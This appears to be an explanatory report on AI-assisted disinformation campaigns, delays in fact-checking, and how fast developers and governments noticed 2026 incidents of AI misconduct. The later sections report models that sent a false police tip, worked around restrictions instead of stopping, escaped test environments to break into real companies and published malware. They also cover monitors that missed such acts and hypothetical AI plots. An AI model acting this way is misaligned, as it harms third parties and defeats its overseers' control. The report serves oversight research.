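A correction on social media usually appears after a false post has already received most of its shares, and a covert campaign can run for more than a year before anyone exposes it. AI-run campaigns can therefore outrun detection and correction, but campaigns run entirely by people could already do that. So far, AI has mostly made propaganda cheaper to produce and more fluent, and many of the campaigns known to have used it attracted few readers.

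### How people build a false story

An influence operation is an organised attempt to change what a public believes or does while hiding who is behind it. The people running one usually choose a theme that already divides their audience. They produce something that looks like evidence, such as a forged letter, and release it through a source that seems unconnected to them. They repeat the claim in many places because repetition makes a statement seem truer. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* calls this effect well established. Finally, they see which versions spread and adjust the next ones.

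In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a Russian operation in Latin America that did several of these things. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the operatives ran a research centre that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region. Its local staff apparently did not know who they worked for, and much of what it published was their original research. The operatives also used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

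The same operatives said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported one such event, a Polish outlet wrote about it, and a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who supported Bandera. OpenAI had not come across an operation with wider reach. Yet AI produced only a minority of the fake material. The operatives mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, in which they sometimes took credit for events they had not caused.

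AI did more for a separate Iranian operation. Its operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, mainly about the conflict between the United States and Iran, in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. ChatGPT polished the articles and drafted pitches to editors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write text that legitimate outlets would publish. The operation placed only six or seven articles a month, so AI mainly improved the writing rather than increasing the volume.

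The Iranian operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. But one of the outlets that published their articles had nearly two million Facebook followers. AI made the comments and the articles easier to write, but the articles had an audience that editors had already built.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet, allows an unusually direct measurement of what AI adds to a disinformation campaign. It belonged to a Russian operation whose staff at first copied articles from other sites almost word for word. On 20 September 2023 they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles with a slant they chose. Researchers could date the change because some of the published text still contained parts of the model's instructions.

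Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied 22,889 of the site's articles from April to November 2023. After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier earlier period. It also covered a wider range of topics, since the operators could take a report from a mainstream source and add the slant themselves. In a survey experiment, 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the change. Readers found the two sets about equally persuasive and the site equally credible.

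Other things may have changed at the site in the same month, so AI may not explain the whole increase. The operation was also prolific before it used AI. It averaged about 650 articles a week over the eight months, most of them low-effort imitations of other people's work. Russia's Internet Research Agency needed 400 people to produce almost 1,000 items a week during the 2016 US election, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, but those items included original posts and fake personas.

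Most of DC Weekly's articles served only to make the site look real. Its operators used it to release more than a dozen carefully made false stories, including one that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated that story on social media. AI made it easier to keep the site looking real, but the study does not show that AI made the false stories spread further.

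Known campaigns have used AI for some steps much more than others:

| Step | What AI makes cheaper | Use in real campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a theme | Sorting the news for useful stories | DC Weekly's operators had AI score articles by importance |
| Making evidence | Drafting forged documents and scripts | The Russian operation in Latin America |
| Creating sources | Writing as several invented people | The Iranian journalists |
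| Repeating | Rewording a message so that the copies do not match | DC Weekly reworded other sites' articles |
| Adapting | Testing many versions and answering readers | Little clear evidence so far |

### What an AI swarm could add

People directed all of these campaigns. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI agents could take over much of that work. They define an AI swarm as a group of AI-run personas that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue shared goals and adapt to reactions. A swarm needs little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

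Such a swarm would be harder to detect than older networks of fake accounts, which could be identified because they posted the same text at the same times. Its personas could write differently from one another, post at different times and hold long conversations. They could also work out which communities were receptive, join them and build trust over months. If one version of a message did well, the whole swarm could adopt it within moments.

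Schroeder and colleagues worry most about false consensus. People often judge a claim by how many others seem to believe it, which makes sense if the others reached their views independently. A thousand personas run by one operator provide no more evidence than one person, but readers can't tell that they share an operator. Someone preparing to seize power could also use a swarm of such personas to harass critics until they withdrew from public life, and to spread doubt about courts and electoral commissions until a postponed election seemed acceptable.

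Most of this is a forecast. The paper says its routes to harm depend on how platforms, advertisers and governments behave. It has firmer evidence for one route, in which operators publish text for AI models to learn from. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, and it appears to be aimed mainly at the programs that collect training data.

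A later paper, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. It divides the use of AI into four levels:

| Level | What AI does | Closest case described here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assisted production | Writes, translates or rewords material for people | DC Weekly |
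| 2. Coordinated personas | Speaks as several invented people under human direction | The Iranian journalists |
| 3. Adaptive campaign | Changes messages and targets with less supervision | None |
| 4. Goal-revising swarm | Also changes the campaign's intermediate aims | None |

According to the paper, mixed teams of people and AI are likely to be the more immediate danger. People would supply local knowledge, trusted accounts and judgement, while AI would translate and produce content in volume.

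The 2025 paper also proposes defences. Platforms would search continuously for suspicious coordination, without having to decide which claims are true, and outsiders would audit the process. Users could choose to see labels on posts that probably came from a swarm. Stronger identity checks would make fake accounts more expensive. Other proposals are to cut off the advertising revenue that manipulation earns and to create an international network of researchers to publish verified reports of attacks.

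Each measure has a drawback. Genuine protests also produce sudden bursts of similar posts, so a detector could mistake citizens for a swarm. Identity checks could expose dissidents who rely on anonymity. Fake accounts raise the engagement figures that platforms sell to advertisers, so platforms have less reason to look for them. Defenders who sent out their own swarms to argue back would be at a disadvantage, because outrage tends to spread better than careful argument and honest campaigners can't impersonate people.

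### Ethiopia and Mali

Ethiopia already has the organisation a swarm would need, but it is made up of people. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues describe a government-organised "media army", paid activists and influencers, and supporters abroad who repeat official messages. Some of the material is now AI-generated, including images, videos and songs in favour of Red Sea access for the landlocked country. Former officials and pro-government accounts have helped it circulate on X and TikTok. The paper does not measure whether this material changed anyone's opinion.

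A government that runs a disinformation campaign can also obstruct the people who would correct it. Ethiopia's government has borrowed the language of fact-checking for its own messages. During Uganda's 2021 election, Facebook suspended accounts linked to the government, and the government then blocked access to Facebook.

In Mali, the state, armed groups and foreign powers already compete to explain the war, and about 68% of journalists in one survey worried about censorship or censored themselves. Rumours can therefore gain authority before anyone checks them. The paper argues that swarms of AI personas could exploit these conditions, but its account is mostly a forecast and does not document a swarm doing so.

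AI works less well in many African languages than in English. This makes fully automated campaigns less convincing, but it also weakens automatic detection, and attackers can hire local speakers to fix the errors. Limited internet access also has a mixed effect. Only 36% of people in the African region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, so most would not see a false post directly. But they might still hear the claim on the radio and never hear the correction posted online.

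### How long campaigns stay hidden

The Iranian operation had been publishing for about 15 months when OpenAI exposed it. Another fake organisation, the International Burke Institute, which posed as a community of experts based in Israel, lasted longer. Cyber Security News reports that the institute's website was registered in February 2025, 18 months before OpenAI linked the institute to a Russian operation.

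Sophisticated AI does not explain the delay. According to OpenAI, AI had a narrow role, mainly in promoting the institute on social media, and OpenAI's models did not write the website. OpenAI also found that 34 of the 36 institute articles it checked were copies. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, notes that the institute's list of affiliates included at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and that none of them had heard of the institute. An email to any of them would have raised the alarm.

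Exposing an operation does not necessarily stop it. The BBC and Clemson researchers revealed DC Weekly's Russian connection in December 2023, less than three months after the site adopted AI, but several similar sites appeared in the following months. OpenAI wrote about a Russian operation it called "Stop News" in October 2024, and *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the company was still banning accounts linked to it a year later. A company can close an operator's accounts in a day, but the operator can open new ones or switch to another company's model.

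### Corrections arrive after most of the shares

Correcting a single post takes hours, but posts also spread within hours. The best data come from Community Notes, a system on X in which volunteers write short corrections. X shows a note to everyone only if enough raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems, and Meta has ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States. An in-depth professional fact-check can take many hours or even days.

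Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, followed 237,677 posts from October 2022 to June 2024. The median fact-checking note appeared 18.1 hours after the post. By then most of the sharing was over, because posts that received a note had on average collected half of their reposts within 6.25 hours. Some notes took far longer, which raised the mean delay to 61.4 hours.

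More recent figures show little improvement. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) found a mean delay of 65.7 hours for notes written between January 2023 and May 2025. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) looked at claims from May and June 2026 that appeared on both X and the rival network Bluesky. When the Bluesky post came before X had a note on the claim, the median wait for that note was about 12.5 hours.

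Notes do reduce sharing once they appear. Chuai and colleagues found that they cut later reposts by 62% on average. A rough calculation shows how much the delay costs. If the reposts still to come halve every 6.25 hours, a note shown after *t* hours prevents this share of all reposts:

0.62 × 2<sup>−*t*/6.25</sup>

| Note appears after | Reposts already made | Share of all reposts prevented |
|---|---|---|
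| 1 hour | 10% | 55% |
| 3 hours | 28% | 44% |
| 9 hours | 63% | 23% |
| 18.1 hours | 87% | 8% |

This curve is a reasonable approximation of how real posts spread. It predicts that 83% of reposts happen within 16 hours, and *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024) measured about 80%. The table probably understates the benefit of speed, since Chuai's team found that early notes also reduced subsequent sharing by a larger percentage than late notes did.

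The measured overall effect is similarly small. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, studied posts from 2023. Notes reduced reposts by 46.1% after the notes appeared, but by only 11.6% over a post's whole life. They reduced views by 13.5% after appearing and by 5.5% overall. Those figures imply that about three-quarters of the reposts and 59% of the views came before the note.

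The delay is most harmful when people act on a claim immediately. If someone posted a false story about polling stations on the morning of an election, the median note would appear after the polls had closed. There would be far more time to correct a lie about a politician's past told months before the vote.

X showed no Community Note on 91% of the posts for which someone had proposed one, according to research cited in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). That figure overstates how often correction fails, because some of those posts were accurate and some contributors write notes only to say that no correction is needed. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of visible notes later disappeared, more often on posts about politics or health.

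### Faster writing still leaves the vote

To correct a post, someone has to notice it, someone has to write a note, and other people have to rate the note. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) timed the last two steps on health posts. The first note took a median of 10.4 hours to appear, and raters took another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict. Even if AI wrote every note instantly, rating would take longer than the 6.25 hours in which a typical post collects half its reposts.

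X has let AI programs propose notes since September 2025, though people still decide which ones to show. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test of one such program, found that raters rejected 1.1% of its notes as unhelpful, compared with 4.1% of notes written by people. But the program submitted notes later than people did, and a smaller share of its notes reached the public.

X's own AI writer has since become much faster. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that in June 2026 it was faster than every other writer on 60% of the posts where others also proposed notes. It wrote 52% of the notes that X showed publicly. The number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% in the year after X admitted AI writers.

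More notes could overwhelm the raters, much as reports of software flaws overwhelmed volunteer maintainers. About half of the undecided notes have fewer than the ten ratings effectively needed for display. So far, X's AI writer has received 22% of all ratings and produced nearly four times as many displayed notes per rating as all other writers combined. This is partly because it chooses posts where a note is likely to succeed, so the advantage may not extend to the most divisive subjects.

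Reusing old notes avoids the vote. Arora and colleagues found that 140 of 340 false or misleading claims corrected on X also appeared on Bluesky. Of the 916 matching posts they identified there, 48% came after X already had a helpful note, so Bluesky could have shown the correction immediately. Their automatic system for matching notes to posts would cost about $151 per million posts. But it was right only 73% of the time, and a platform that attached the wrong correction to one post in four would soon lose its users' trust. The method also works only for claims that already have a note.

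Ordinary replies also provide early correction, and they don't need a vote. Zhang and colleagues classified about 15% of the comments on misleading posts as fact-checking. But anyone can reply, including a swarm used to make a true claim look false. Organised groups could also vote down helpful notes, a risk that Razuvayevskaya and colleagues mention. X requires note contributors to have a verified phone number and six months of history, which would slow a swarm but might not stop one whose operators are willing to wait.

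### Are fears of AI disinformation overblown?

Sceptics point out that falsehoods were plentiful before AI and that attention is much harder to get. DC Weekly could fill its pages by copying, and one person could type a forged letter. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI lets operators produce more but does not solve their main problem, distribution. According to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*, an OpenAI report from February 2026 found that a campaign's impact depended more on the reach and coordination of its accounts than on AI-generated content alone. OpenAI also described a campaign that spread false claims about stolen ChatGPT data, which stayed on one platform and got little or no response to most of its posts.

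Reaching people does not necessarily change their minds, either. The Internet Research Agency reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users around the 2016 election. On Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. AI-generated fake images and recordings appeared during the 2024 elections in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, but Schroeder, Cha and colleagues report no measured effect on any of the results. In the 2026 US midterms, heavy spending on AI-generated advertisements did not visibly help the Republicans. The persuasion experiments do not contradict this record, because the researchers provided the audience.

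These studies could easily miss an effect small enough to matter only in a close election. They also cover only the campaigns that somebody found, and OpenAI can't see operators who run downloadable models themselves. Linvill thinks the Russians' use of ChatGPT as a shortcut helped get them caught, so more careful operators may still be undetected.

This objection has limits, because even an operation that hides who runs it has to show its messages to the people it wants to influence. If an undetected campaign had influenced millions of people, somebody would probably have noticed its claims, even without knowing where they came from. The main exception is campaigns in private groups, since researchers usually can't read the messages there.

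Another reply is that disinformation can succeed without persuading anyone of a particular claim. The Internet Research Agency also aimed to spread uncertainty and distrust. If people learn that much of what they read online may come from machines, they may stop believing accurate reports too, or accuse human opponents of being bots. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues suggest that some operators would welcome exposure, because news of the manipulation would add to the confusion.

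Nobody has yet measured how much of this doubt AI causes. Trust in governments and the media was falling before AI could write convincing text, and some people have responded to unreliable posts by turning to established news sources, which may leave them better informed. But doubt would be particularly useful to someone trying to overturn an election. The plotter would only need most voters to be unsure of the true result for a few days, not to believe a false one. A prompt denial from the electoral commission would not help much if people had already stopped trusting the commission.

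## How quickly do companies and governments notice and act?

In the best-documented cases of AI misconduct in 2026, developers took between a week and seven months to notice what their models had done. In most cases they then told the people affected within about ten days. Governments took longer to act, partly because they heard about the incidents from the companies.

None of these models was preparing a catastrophe, and none is known to have hidden its actions from its developer. The cases therefore show how quickly companies and governments notice and act under fairly easy conditions.

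### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published an account two days later.

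Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and nobody had asked it to deceive the police. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, so it probably did no harm, but no detective could investigate it and find that the witness did not exist. The police learned of the tip only from Anthropic, 81 days after it arrived, and called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to report it, so reporting it immediately would have shortened the delay by only nine days.

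The tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude ran commands on someone else's server or reached data that required a fee or an access token. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that most of the incidents followed a pattern Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, but this is hard for outsiders to check because it did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request.

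The US State Department identified itself as one of the organisations affected. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that a model Anthropic was testing had sent the department one visa application in May and 19 in August through a public web form. Officials processed none of them. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the department on 8 October. If Anthropic had noticed the first application within a month or two, it could have prevented the other 19.

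Anthropic told the government that all this activity had stopped. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations and began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). It could do this quickly because it controlled the tests.

### Break-ins during safety tests

More serious incidents had come to light in July. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it on its own systems and announced the breach on 16 July, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its side only on 19 July. The next day it connected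 this activity to Hugging Face, informed the company and began to contain the problem. It went public on 21 July.

The victim announced the break-in three days before the developer noticed anything. If the victim had not been monitoring its own systems, the incident might have stayed hidden for longer.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day after finding suspicious records. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

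Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. By then it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest break-ins dated from April, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months. Once it looked, it found the evidence in two days.

An automatic system responded much faster in one of these cases. A Claude model had published a malicious program in PyPI, a public library of software written in Python. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real computer systems had already run it. A person watching the tests would also have had time to intervene, since each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

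The July review missed a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that was going to investigate. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure and said the models arguably had good reason to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models acted recklessly and discounted considerable evidence that the systems were real. The difference affects the remedy, because disconnecting the test machines would not make the models less reckless elsewhere.

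| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | Developer noticed | Affected parties told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Three sets of break-ins by Claude | From April | 23–24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Fourth break-in by Claude | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
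| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |

Noticing took most of the time in nearly every case, as in the botulism outbreak. Open-source maintainers fell behind because they received too many reports of flaws, whereas these developers received none until someone searched the records.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system, built by the end of August, that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic could now notice that kind of misconduct in seconds instead of months. But the system probably would not have caught the false tip, because the model was supposed to be using the web.

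### Stopping a model before release

A developer can act fastest before a model has customers. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

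OpenAI did not need a regulator's permission to do this, and no customer had to stop using the model. HAWK's designers were able to withdraw their scheme quickly for the same reason. OpenAI lost a planned product because of its decision, but it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

A developer can also intervene before it considers a release. By 20 July, OpenAI had paused limited internal access to a model after failures during long tasks, according to the reference site Agentpedia.

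This kind of response works only if the tests reveal the problem. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal that Claude Mythos 5, which published the malicious program, could behave so badly. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real. The tests can also cause harm. The break-ins all happened during evaluations of a kind that developers run before release, so shelving the models afterwards would not have protected the victims.

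### When must a company report an incident?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, sets specific deadlines. California and New York have passed their own laws.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | What starts the clock |
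|---|---|---|
| EU code: serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The company learns that its model was involved |
| EU code: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | As above |
| EU code: a death | 10 days | As above |
| EU code: other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | As above |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The company discovers the incident |
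| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | The company determines that an incident has occurred |

Under all of these rules, the deadline is counted from when the company learns of an incident, not from when it happens. If a 72-hour deadline had applied to the false police tip, Anthropic would have had until 1 October to report it, and the police would have heard after 75 days instead of 81. A company that rarely checks its records could meet every deadline and still report incidents months after they happen. Counting from the incident itself would be unfair to a company that had no way of knowing about it, but a regulator could require companies to search their records at fixed intervals.

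The rules also differ in which incidents are reportable. California's rule covers deaths and injuries from certain failures, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Most of the 2026 incidents probably fall outside that definition, because nobody was hurt. The deception clause could matter more for preparation, since it could apply to an AI that hid a plot from its developer before anyone was harmed. The EU code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, so the July break-ins are more likely to be reportable there.

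A proposed federal law, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, developers would have to report events such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, unless they happened during "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) That exception would cover the hacking evaluations in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked real companies.

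### How governments responded

Two members of Congress introduced the Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. They could move this fast because they already had a draft dated 13 July, before the public knew about the break-in. But the bill has no effect until Congress passes it.

The White House also responded quickly in October. On the day Anthropic published its report, officials declared that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". Until then, the administration had relied on voluntary commitments, such as a September agreement by the heads of leading AI companies to police themselves, which President Trump called "morally binding". Curi and her colleagues noted that officials did not explain in the October statement what would happen to a company that failed to comply.

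The European Union has clearer legal powers and has moved more slowly. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in 12 days before these powers took effect.

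By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The investigations would then begin at least 19 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and they would be only the first step toward a possible fine. Both companies released newer models in November, so the investigations would concern incidents involving older ones.

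The Commission may also lack authority over the tests in which the break-ins happened. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers those tests. If the lawyers are right, the EU could act against a model once it was on the market, but not while its developer was testing it.

Much of this delay has a purpose, because a regulator that can impose enormous fines should collect evidence and let the company defend itself. A few months' delay also did little further damage, since the developers had already stopped the tests. The same delay would matter far more if an AI were still preparing something and its developer had not noticed or was taking part.

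### Why preparation is harder to notice than an accident

An accident often has a victim who can complain. Hugging Face, for example, noticed the break-in to its systems and announced it before OpenAI did. But a plotter who reads technical manuals, writes software and rents computers may harm nobody until the last step of the plan. Even victims often failed to notice in 2026, including two of the companies that Claude broke into and the police who received the false tip.

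Each step of a plot can also look normal. Anthropic could search for its break-ins because a test that should have had no internet access showed signs of a connection. A plot that begins with legal research has no equally simple sign. People may notice it only when they connect several steps, which a plotter can spread over different accounts, companies and months.

Rare plots are hard to find even with a good monitor. As a hypothetical example, suppose ten out of ten million conversations with an AI involve a plot, and a monitor flags 99% of those ten but also one in 1,000 innocent conversations. It would produce about ten correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. Investigators would have to check about 1,000 people to find each plotter, and they could seldom justify drastic action based on one alarm.

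Anthropic faced a similar problem of scale when it widened its search for break-ins. An automatic scan of the 481 million records flagged 9.2 million for closer review. At one minute per record, a person would have needed about 77 years of full-time work to review them. Anthropic used Claude instead, and the search found the same four incidents, which involved only seven test runs.

That search was also easier than a search for a hostile AI might be, because Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal what it had done, and each run involved only one copy of the model. Even so, when Anthropic tried new monitors on the old records, the ones that relied on the models' written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder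 to monitor* (December 2026) that the most capable models are becoming harder to oversee.

Unlike an accident, preparation can last long enough to give responders several chances to catch it. Anthropic, for example, detected the 2025 espionage campaign while it was still under way. But if an AI company's own leaders were behind a plot, the people best placed to notice it would have a reason to keep quiet.

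### Two responses to Ebola

Institutions responded at very different speeds when Ebola spread in West Africa in 2014.

Nigeria responded quickly to Ebola in 2014. On 20 July, a man visibly ill with the disease landed in Lagos, one of Africa's largest cities, on a flight that had started in Liberia. Three days later, the health ministry and its partners had set up a centre to manage the response, according to Shuaib and colleagues (2014) in *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak — Nigeria, July–September 2014*. Health workers traced nearly 900 people who might have been exposed. Twenty people fell ill and eight of them died. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the country free of Ebola on 20 October.

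The response in Guinea, where the epidemic began, was much slower. The first known patient fell ill in late December 2013. Health workers investigated a cluster of deaths in January but suspected cholera, and a laboratory identified Ebola only in March, according to the WHO's *One year into the Ebola epidemic* (2015). The WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, more than four months later. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000 people, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone.

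Ebola was much easier to recognise in Nigeria than in Guinea. Nigerian doctors were treating a sick traveller from a country with a known epidemic, while Guinea's doctors had never seen an Ebola outbreak and the early symptoms resembled those of common diseases. This explains the first three months of delay in Guinea but not the next four, after the disease had been identified. The Associated Press reported in 2015, citing internal emails, that senior WHO officials had resisted declaring an emergency partly because they feared angering the affected countries and harming their economies.

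Nigeria also had a plan that its staff had practised. In 2012 it had set up an emergency centre to fight polio, and the health ministry put that centre's deputy manager in charge of the Ebola response. He had the authority to direct the work, and many of the staff already knew how to trace people and report to a central office. The WHO, by contrast, hesitated to use its authority to declare an emergency.

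When Anthropic found the suspicious test records in July 2026, its position was more like Nigeria's, because the sign was clear and the company could stop its own tests that day. An early sign of covert preparation would probably be more like the deaths in Guinea, because it would have an ordinary explanation that was usually correct. The people who saw it might also lack the authority to act. For example, an employee at a cloud company might notice a customer renting an unusual number of computers but have no grounds to refuse the business and no agreed official to call.

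## Can the responders close the gap?

Responders can use AI to work faster and also make an attacker's speed matter less. They can remove the weaknesses a plot depends on, help society withstand attacks, or prepare before attackers get the same tools.

### Which steps can AI speed up?

AI helps most with the early steps of a response, which are mostly reading and comparing records. Later steps often need someone's permission or cooperation.

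| Step | What AI can do | What still depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Spot an escape from a test environment within seconds | Companies and agencies have to share signs that look harmless separately |
| Verify | Help an expert test a claim in days, as Saarinen did with an attack on HAWK | Someone has to trust the result enough to act on it |
| Attribute | Search millions of records for a cause | Courts need evidence that the accused can challenge |
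| Decide | Set out options and forecast their effects | Only certain officials have the legal authority |
| Act | Disconnect an infected computer | Staff have to keep essential services running |
| Spread the remedy | Write patches and corrections | Users have to install a patch, and patients have to accept a treatment |

Some of the remaining delay protects people. A judge examines a request for a search warrant so that the police can't search anyone they like, and an AI that granted warrants instantly would remove that protection.

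In *Machine Speed is a lie*, Marcus Hutchins (2026), the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, shows how a slow late step can cancel out a gain in an early one. He cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to get from the first computer they entered to another machine or a more powerful account, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. Many companies now buy AI that sorts security alarms more quickly, but other departments often have to discuss what to do about a serious alarm, and the whole process can take days. If removing the intruder takes 30 minutes, the response would come too late to stop the average attack even if AI sorted the alarm instantly.

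Hutchins also thinks that defensive AI has a harder job, because an attacker's AI can try something and usually see at once whether it worked. A defender's AI has to work out where the intruder is, what they have taken and whether they have really gone, without raising too many false alarms, interrupting the business or breaking the law.

### Should defenders teach AI to hack?

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that defenders can't predict AI attacks without building AI attackers of their own. Its reasoning starts from the cost of an attack. To use invented numbers, suppose a tailored break-in costs $10,000 in skilled labour and has a one in ten chance of earning $50,000. The attacker loses an average of $5,000 per attempt. If an AI agent can make the attempt for $100, the attacker profits on average even if the chance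 of success is only one in a hundred. Small organisations that were never worth a hacker's time then become targets.

AI companies try to prevent this by filtering training data, teaching models to refuse and restricting access. Zhuo and colleagues reply that attackers can remove these protections from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They propose three measures:

- Researchers would build tests that cover a whole attack, including steps that existing tests leave out, such as combining several flaws.
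- Developers would train agents by letting them practise on simulated networks, where a computer can check whether each attack worked.
- Only audited, isolated networks would run the attacking agents. Developers would use what these agents found to train separate defensive agents, which could detect and repair flaws but not attack, and would release only those.

Attackers can use the same skills, as Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge. They write that once agents match expert hackers, it will be even harder to ensure that only responsible researchers use them. They add that training a model to refuse may not be enough, and suggest strict access controls instead. But OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-funded developers, both failed to isolate the hacking tests in which their models broke into real companies.

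Defensive work can also help attackers, since a published fix can reveal the flaw before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A defensive agent that wrote fixes faster than users installed them would therefore reveal more flaws that attackers could still exploit.

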